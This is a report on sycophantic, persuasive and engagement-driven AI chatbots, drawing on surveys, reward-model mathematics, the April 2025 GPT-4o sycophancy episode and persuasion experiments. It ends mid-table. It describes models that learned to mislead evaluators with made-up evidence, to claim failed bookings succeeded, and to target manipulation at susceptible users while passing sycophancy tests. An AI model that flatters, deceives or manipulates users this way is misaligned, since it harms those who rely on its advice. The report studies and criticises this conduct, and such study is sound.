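# Convincing and Addictive AI Systems: Harms, Benefits and Policy in Advice and Companionship

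## What convincing and addictive AI systems are, and where people meet them

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. People use them to look things up, to write, to get advice about health, money and relationships, and for company. Many are convincing, meaning that they can change people's minds and that their answers tend to sound right even when they are wrong. Some also draw people back for reasons other than usefulness, which is roughly what critics mean when they call them addictive. The same qualities make a chatbot a good explainer and a pleasant companion, so most of the argument is about when chatbots do more good than harm, and for whom.

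A fifty-year-old man feels tightness in his chest after dinner and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot calmly replies that acid reflux is the most likely cause, explains how stomach acid irritates the gullet, and suggests an antacid. He can't tell from the answer whether he has reflux or a heart problem. If he has reflux, the advice saves him a bad night and perhaps a doctor's fee. If the tightness comes from his heart, the same advice delays urgent treatment by hours.

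The same problem arises with quarrels. A respondent to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, described arguing with a boyfriend about how often to be intimate. The respondent never told friends about it but wrote to ChatGPT, which "validates my feelings with reasoning". ChatGPT had only one side of the story, and a friend who knew the couple might have disagreed, though the validation may have been deserved.

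### The systems

Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text of their own. A later stage of training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves towards users, often using people's ratings of its answers. Because people tend to rate pleasing answers highly, post-training explains much of the behaviour described below.

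Most people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Other apps, such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, are built for companionship. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) described these as artificial personas, often with human-like avatars, adjustable personalities and long-term memory. A companion chatbot is any chatbot that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant. ChatGPT is therefore a companion chatbot for somebody who confides in it every night, but not for somebody who only uses it to fix spreadsheets.

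A sensitive domain is an area where bad advice or dependence can do serious harm: health, money, intimate relationships, and childhood.

### Three traits

Persuasion is the power to change what someone believes or does. A chatbot can answer each of a person's reasons for a false belief, at any length and without losing patience, which makes it a promising tool for debunking. It could also persuade a frightened patient to see a doctor. The same ability can be used to convince people of false claims or to sell them something.

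People are used to treating fluency as a sign of knowledge. This is a fair rule of thumb for humans, since someone who knows no medicine usually stumbles when asked to explain a blood test. It fails for chatbots because an LLM writes fluently whether it is right or wrong, so its wrong answers can also sound plausible.

Chatbots still have real benefits for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, found that between 20% and 25% used chatbots to understand lab results or to learn more about a treatment or a doctor's diagnosis. Explaining clearly what a doctor has already established is close to the best use of a chatbot that writes fluently. A quarter used them to diagnose symptoms, which is riskier. Of all those who used chatbots for health, 47% called the information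 extremely or very helpful and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. Those ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because few people who ask what is wrong with them can judge whether the answer is correct.

The third trait is that these systems draw people back. They do this through constant availability, reassurance, and what researchers call relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning displays of personality, feeling and personal interest that invite a social bond. For some people this is good. One respondent to the Elon survey, whose health conditions kept them isolated, relied on AI for their social needs, and another had no friends and enjoyed having "someone" to chat with. Less happy cases can look ordinary. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas recalled being so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether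 he would be OK. Such reassurance can get a nervous student through an evening, but it can also wear off in ten minutes and leave him asking again.

These traits often occur together, usually because of sycophancy, which Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) broadly define in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* as agreeing with users even when the agreement is not warranted. Agreement strengthens users' beliefs, makes answers feel right and is pleasant to return to. In the Elon survey, 35% of those who used AI for personal purposes felt that their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% felt that it sometimes wanted to keep them talking.

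### Heavy use, dependence and addiction

Heavy use means only that a person spends a lot of time using a system. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 24% of US adults used chatbots daily and 4% almost constantly, and some of these people are surely programmers who use them for work.

Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort, or feeling distress without it. Someone who uses a chatbot for only twenty minutes a day can be dependent on it. When the Elon researchers asked respondents how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Missing something a lot is milder than distress, so the 24% is better read as an upper limit on dependence in that group.

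Behavioural addiction is a pattern of use that a person cannot control and continues despite serious harm. Gambling is the standard example, but researchers dispute whether the term fits chatbots at all. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, distinguished liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two normally rise and fall together, but sometimes people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. In rare, severe cases, the result is a dependency that damages health or livelihood. Far more often, the harm is milder, and the activity takes time away from sleep, exercise or friends.

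Using the word "addiction" loosely hides these differences. Half of Americans call themselves addicted to their phones, as Kirk and colleagues noted, but the share with a disorder is clearly smaller. Hours of use are also a poor guide to harm. The Star's *Survey* (2025) described a study in which 10-year-olds who spent more hours on screens weren't necessarily more prone to suicidal behaviour, but those who used them compulsively or addictively were.

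### From ELIZA to general assistants

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the first famous chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. The program picked out keywords in what a person typed and turned the sentence back as a question, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find people confiding in it. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed. For decades, most chatbots ran on similar hand-written rules. In 2017 Eugenia Kuyda launched Replika, an app offered as a friend, after building a bot from a dead friend's messages. Character.AI followed in 2022 with characters that users could write themselves. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a general assistant, and people began telling it their troubles although it wasn't marketed as a confidant. Pew Research Center put its use at 18% of US adults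 in 2023 and 44% in 2026.

### How many people seek advice and company

Published estimates of the share of people who use AI for company or emotional support range from 4% to 72%, mostly because surveys word their questions differently. Young people have received the most attention. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed US teenagers for *How Teens Use and View AI*. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries. The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*.

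| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Medical advice | 20% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | US adults | Any of eight health-related reasons | 34% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users | Any of seven personal uses, including amusement, in six months | 27% |
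| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, aged 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Gault | 16 countries, aged 15–22 | Advice | 68% |
| Gault | 16 countries, aged 15–22 | Companionship | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | US teenagers | Any use of an AI companion, ever | 72% |

The 72% in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), far above Pew's 12%, is based on a broad definition that included role-play with fictional characters, chatting about one's day, and using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion. The Elon figure is also broad: 66% of the people counted had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, compared with 38% who had used one for advice on personal matters and 20% who had used one when lonely.

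The UK figure of 33% is probably the best single estimate for adults. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the census, but the participants had signed up for a month-long study of talking to an AI, so they may be keener on the technology than other adults. Regular use was much rarer, at 8% weekly and 4% daily.

Young adults are much more likely than older adults to get emotional support from chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over. But Kikuchi and colleagues found that 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% thought the opposite.

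Children also talk to AI about their health and feelings. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI. LM Lamplighter (2026) reports that 57% of those users had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Twelve percent said they would take a question about their health or body to a chatbot before a parent, teacher or other trusted adult, as did 27% of daily users.

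Most people who turn to AI for company or support use general assistants. Among the UK adults who had done so, 68% had used a general assistant and 5% an app designed for companionship. Similarly, 83% of respondents to the Elon survey used ChatGPT and 8% used Character.AI. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) counted 110 companion platforms, but research or regulation limited to those platforms will miss most of the people who use AI this way.

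Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cited an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. Practical guidance, a category that includes much ordinary advice, made up another 28.8%. The 1.9% figure is compatible with a third of adults having sought support, because someone who sends hundreds of messages about work and one about a divorce belongs to that third but adds only one message about relationships.

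### What each kind of evidence can show

The theory of how developers train chatbots gives reasons to expect the three traits, but it cannot show how strong they are or that anyone is harmed.

The best tool for testing whether a chatbot changes people is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), in which researchers assign people to conditions by chance. If one group talks to a flattering chatbot and the other to a neutral one, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a later difference larger than luck would produce can be attributed to the chatbot. Researchers report the difference as an effect size, often in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people vary; 0.2 is conventionally small. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their social lives at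 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 for those given a neutral one, an effect size of 0.20. Most people would not notice such a change in themselves, though it could matter across millions of users.

Trials are short and seldom recruit people in crisis. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that an experiment that introduces people to AI can reveal effects only on new users, so they paid existing users to stop using it. Clinical trials of therapy chatbots test whether a purpose-made product relieves a diagnosed condition or its symptoms, and a good result does not transfer to a general assistant.

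Usage records show what large numbers of people do, without relying on their memory, but reveal little about what happens to them afterwards. Surveys can capture people's feelings and reasons but are weak at establishing cause and effect. The JED Foundation, a US mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that those who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health. Kayla Anderson, who leads its research, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use was contributing to the distress or distressed students were turning to AI. Gallup's researchers gave the same warning about their finding that young people with AI companions were lonelier.

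Case reports and lawsuits concern the worst outcomes, which are too rare for most experiments to detect. A well-documented case can show what a chatbot wrote to one person over months in more detail than any survey, but it can't show how common such cases are and can seldom show whether the person would have come to harm anyway. A legal complaint is also one side's account until a court has tested it.

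## Why training for approval and engagement produces these traits

Before post-training, an LLM does little more than continue a text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's systems score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score reflects correctness, safety and helpfulness, but also whether users like the answer, and rewarding the model for being liked causes most of the problems.

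### From preferences to a score

Human raters are too slow to score every answer during training, so developers build a stand-in for them. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters would choose one answer over the other. The most common formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

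P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so a correct answer scores higher only to the extent that raters notice it is correct and care about that.

Suppose the man with tightness in his chest adds that he is sure it's only reflux. In answer A, the chatbot agrees and suggests an antacid. In answer B, it says that it can't rule out a heart problem from a description and that he should get urgent help. B is right, but most raters aren't doctors. Suppose being right adds only 0.8 to B's score, while being reassuring adds 1.2 to A's. A then leads by 0.4, and by the formula 60% of raters prefer it.

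Training can turn this modest preference into a strong habit. In the standard mathematical description, the trained model gives each answer in proportion to how often the original model gave it, multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β (beta) is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model gave A 30% of the time and B 70%. A's share rises to 39% with β at 1, 76% with β at 5, and 96% with β at 10. The chatbot then gives B, the honest answer, only 4% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred it. If raters had instead valued correctness at 1.6, 60% of them would have preferred B, and the same heavy training would have cut A to under 1%. Approval training can therefore make a chatbot more honest, provided the raters are good judges.

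Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general version of this result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for this kind of training. Under light training, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a user's false belief earn more reward on average than answers that correct it. Heavy training gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a few exceptionally well-liked flattering answers can increase sycophancy even when the average favours correction. In either case, training amplifies a bias already in the ratings. There is little to amplify if the original model almost never flatters. Starting from 1% instead of 30%, the lightest push in the example raises A only to 1.5%. In the accompanying experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted which way a model's behaviour would drift.

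In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), about 1,600 people judged advice on quarrels. Half read an answer to a made-up dilemma, and half discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Both groups rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. As the example shows, even a preference this small can be enough for training to make a model sycophantic.

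A single rating also doesn't separate comfort ("That sounds exhausting") from judgement ("you were right to shout at her"), as a good adviser would. If a person approves of a reply containing both, the rating counts in favour of both. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise LLMs for well-being, describes the resulting models as confusing emotional support with agreement.

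### Convincing without being right

The same process can make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models of that time to answer questions about a long passage and argue for their answers, and to write short programs. The researchers knew the right answers for both tasks. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

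Approval training raised the share of outputs that people accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. People also became worse at catching mistakes. On reading questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with one built for the task. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

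After training, the model argued better for its wrong answers. Before, it might begin by defending one choice and end up defending the other, which revealed the error. Afterwards it argued consistently, and supported its answer with selected fragments of the passage or made-up evidence that sounded relevant. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of its invented statistics. The faulty programs became harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that the students thought to run.

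A control experiment points to the reward as the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. Their evaluators had limited time and their models were far smaller than today's, so the exact percentages don't apply to current chatbots. In mathematics and programming, developers can now often reward correctness directly, because software can check a proof or run a program. But software can't check personal advice, such as whether someone should leave her husband, so rewards for it still depend on people's judgement of what sounds right.

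### Training on users' own behaviour

Companies can gather evidence of preferences from users without paying raters. Engagement optimisation means training or designing a product to increase how long or how often people use it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and unusually open case of this at Chai, a companion app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures.

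The company trained a reward model on its users' conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. In live tests, the best versions lengthened conversations by up to 70%, even though the chatbot itself never changed. Another experiment tested three targets for the reward model over thirty days, comparing each with the same chatbot without a reward model.

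| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that prolonged the chat produced the longest conversations but kept the fewest users of the three approaches. Avoiding replies that annoyed users brought more of them back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly found that users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, came back less often if they had the longest sessions. Long conversations and repeat use are therefore different kinds of engagement, and a company that wants loyal customers has some reason not to simply maximize conversation length. But none of Chai's measures could distinguish users who came back because the app cheered them up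 from those who came back because they couldn't sleep without it.

Another weakness of users' ratings is that users differ and the model can often tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training and behaved almost impeccably at first. When every simulated user rewarded harmful validation, it learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, violence and theft in users who wanted that encouragement. In a booking task where users couldn't see that the booking had failed, the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

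The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. In conversations styled on therapy, the model learned to recognise these users from their messages. It encouraged their destructive plans and gave sound advice to everyone else. This earned the most reward, since the other 98% would have punished bad advice. Standard tests of sycophancy showed no difference from the original model, because test questions don't resemble messages from susceptible people. Training on paid raters' judgments is safer in this respect, since the model usually has no information about the rater and can't tailor its answers.

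The study involved no real people, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), on LLMs that compete for audiences, notes that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might weaken the effect. But the result requires only a small minority of users who reward harmful answers, and hundreds of millions of users very likely include some.

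### Does warmth itself cause errors?

Some developers train directly for a friendly manner. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had a model rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies. The original models erred on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical exam questions. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, which is when a companion chatbot would seem most welcome. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

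Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control on three other models. They left the tone of the replies unchanged and found that accuracy could still fall. On one model, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 9 points whether or not the replies were warm. On another, a trivia score fell by 14 points after neutral training and by only 5 after warm training. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between the long, rambling conversations used in training and the short factual questions used in testing.

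Warmth does account for some of the loss in their own figures, though. When they used training data closer to the tests, most of the losses disappeared, but training for uniform warmth still lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. Matching the tone to the task, with warmth for emotional support and firmness when a user pressed a mistaken view, gave better scores on that test every time. Two of the three models were small, and small models may be harmed more by any retraining. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that four models could become safer and still give warmer answers than before. Uniform warmth probably does reduce accuracy somewhat, but a developer who trains for both warmth and accuracy can keep most of each.

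### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI unintentionally tested much of this on its own users. A routine update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, included changes to memory, fresher data and better use of feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

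*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose a new version of ChatGPT, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The chosen version, known internally as HH, did well on tests of intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, which compared a small share of users who got the new version with the rest, people preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

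Before OpenAI launches a model, staff talk with it in what the company calls a vibe check. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new model, HH, was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. OpenAI gave more weight to good test scores and satisfied users than to the unease of a few experts.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users complained at once about absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI described more serious problems, saying the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Sam Altman, the chief executive,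 admitted that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

The rollback didn't fix the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out that Altman had complained about the last couple of updates, and one of those was the March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

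OpenAI's account is the best real-world evidence that training for approval produces sycophancy, because the company had access to the training data and traced a burst of sycophancy to users' approval. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with and without the thumbs-up reward, so this wasn't a clean experiment. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment, and also thought that the memory feature sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

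### Liking, wanting and the single conversation

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This matters partly because liking an experience is different from wanting to repeat it. Kirk and colleagues describe a theory in which the intensity of an experience shapes its appeal at first, and repetition then determines whether liking and wanting diverge. They have diverged for someone who picks up a phone fifty times a day but enjoys it perhaps five times.

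A rating given after one conversation measures how much the user likes the model on the first day. It misses the habituation that comes later, so it will tend to overrate whatever is charming at first. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the extra appeal of relationship-seeking models shrank by 62% between the first session and the twentieth. Return visits measure something closer to wanting, which is no better as a measure of benefit, because people return to slot machines as well as to useful things like a good dictionary.

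Scoring answers one at a time creates another distortion. Suppose an anxious student asks five times in an evening whether he will pass his chemistry test, and gives each reassuring reply a thumbs-up. The training data then contain five successes. A chatbot that spent the evening teaching him chemistry might get one thumbs-up, or none if he found it tedious. Scoring over many exchanges would help only if the developer also changed what it counted as success. Williams and colleagues expect better long-term training on users' feedback to make manipulation more effective, since the model could work towards approval over many exchanges.

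### What companies gain

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, which some employees found odd. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. That October, two months after OpenAI released a less validating model, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

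That reply has some merit, and a stronger version of it considers how companies make money. A site funded by advertising earns more from every extra minute of use. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for five hours, but the five hours cost the company far more in computing, so a subscription business should want satisfied customers who renew without spending hours a day on the product. Employers who pay for a chatbot want correct work and have little use for praise. Flattery can also drive people away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed it stopped having conversations with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. Public ridicule ended the April update in less than a week.

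These pressures only discourage flattery that people notice and dislike. The same update had won its A/B test, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study mistook sycophantic advice for better advice. Some users of the less validating 2025 model complained that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon offered a choice of personalities, one of them "friendly". Subscriptions remove the reward for long sessions but still reward attachment, because a customer who can't bear to cancel renews as reliably as one who finds the product useful. The counter-argument is therefore fairly convincing for assistants that people use mostly for work, but much weaker for companionship apps.

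### Why theory can't give the size of the harm

The mathematics can predict the direction in which a biased reward pushes a model. How far the model moves depends on how biased the raters are, how strongly the developer optimizes for the reward and what else the reward includes, and companies publish little about these factors. In the chest-pain example, the result ranged from 39% to 96% depending on β, even with the same raters. Williams and colleagues assumed that 2% of users were susceptible, but nobody knows the true figure.

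Even a full account of the model's behaviour would not show how flattery affects users. A flattered user may dismiss the compliment, enjoy it and forget it, or act on it and lose her savings, and a reward model does not predict which will happen. OpenAI could have learned a good deal about these effects from the April update, which reached ChatGPT's users all at once. But it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it had very little data on what happened to users, despite having good data on what they liked.

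## Experiments on persuasion

Researchers have measured persuasion better than the other two traits. They ask people what they think, let a chatbot argue with them, and ask again. Most experiments use a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 might mean "definitely false" and 100 "definitely true". A control group gives the same ratings but has no persuasive conversation. Researchers need this group because ratings change even without persuasion, and people who start near one end of the scale tend to answer a little nearer the middle the second time. If the final ratings average 58 in the persuasion group and 49 in the control group, the effect is 9 points.

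That average could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly, or that a fifth of people moved 45 points and the rest didn't move. It also doesn't show whether people's new beliefs are more accurate than their old ones.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers told each model to persuade people of an assigned position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points, or 15 among people who initially disagreed.

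Making models larger and tailoring arguments to personal data both had small effects on persuasion, though many people fear they will make AI irresistible. The researchers estimated that ten times more computing power in training adds 1.6 points. Giving the model a person's own explanation of their views, or training it on details such as age and political party, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

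Post-training mattered more than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also picked replies with a reward model, as the companion app Chai did, but theirs predicted how far each reply would shift someone's belief. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The largest gain from post-training was 51%. The method added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, but the small model's result means that a persuasive AI needn't be expensive or come from a company with safeguards.

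Prompting also made the models more persuasive. Each model received one of eight prompts, and the most effective was an instruction to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners regard highly, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

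Among newer models, a prompt to use many facts doesn't always increase persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same fact-heavy prompt on models from late 2025. They measured the effect as the change in the share of people who supported the chatbot's side. The prompt raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. Without the prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to act, such as by calling their representative, and conversations with more of this urging shifted people further towards the chatbot's side. This is only a correlation, since a model may suggest action once someone already seems convinced.

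Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with campaign advertising. Chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges raised support by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The video lasted at most a minute and the typical chat lasted seven turns, so the chatbots' advantage may come partly from holding people's attention for longer.

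### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using another AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate. But changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The fact-heavy prompt reduced the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. When the researchers combined the most persuasive choices of model, prompt and training, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points. The chatbot then made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

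The experiment gives little support for the idea that lies persuade better than truths. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, an account by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts uses up the reliable ones. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that "you eventually are going to run out of good ones" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

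This is only mildly reassuring. The falsehoods may be a by-product, but listeners still believe some of them because they can't check 22 claims in nine minutes.

### Voters in three countries

Rand also helped lead experiments on real elections, which *Nature* published the same week. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and matched each at random with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbot was told to be respectful and stick to facts. People who already favoured its candidate became slightly more supportive. Opponents moved further, by up to about 4 points out of 100 after six minutes of conversation. Science News reports that Harris voters moved more, while Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump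 voters did.

Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opponents by roughly 10 points. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump and Harris long before, which would explain the smaller effect there. These results are based on stated intentions, and the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

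In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, although all had the same instructions. A user who asks for the case for each side may therefore get answers that sound equally confident but differ in accuracy.

### Chatbots against paid persuaders

Opinions about a candidate have no right answer, so these experiments can't show whether persuasion left anyone better informed. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, used a quiz instead. They recruited 1,242 Americans. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. One question was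 which civilisation lacked a written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh", which the researchers had invented. Others were about the weather or the economy two weeks later, so nobody could look up the answers. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned £10 bonuses, twice the basic fee.

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, participants scored higher and earned more when Claude argued for right answers, and scored lower and earned less when it argued for wrong ones. Participants had money at stake, so politeness to the researchers can't easily explain the result.

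The human persuaders were ordinary participants, and professionals might do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this with a canvassing firm. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and the firm's canvassers each tried to persuade people to give to charity. The model explained what a donation would achieve, and it was again more effective than the humans. Canvassers don't usually work by typing, though, so the result might be different in person.

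### One chatbot, two funds

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the clearest test of how the same persuasive power can help or harm. Participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% at the end, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

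Fund A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units a period, and fund B is better for anyone investing more. From a purchase of 45 units, A leaves 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 units before any growth, and B leaves 39 × 0.97 = 37.8. From a purchase of 100 units, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2. Both funds track the same index, so growth multiplies the two amounts equally, and the better choice doesn't depend on the investor's appetite for risk. The researchers therefore have a right answer to compare choices against, which real financial advice seldom offers.

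Of the participants who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which had secret instructions to promote one fund, or a human adviser, who earned a commission if the participant chose a particular fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
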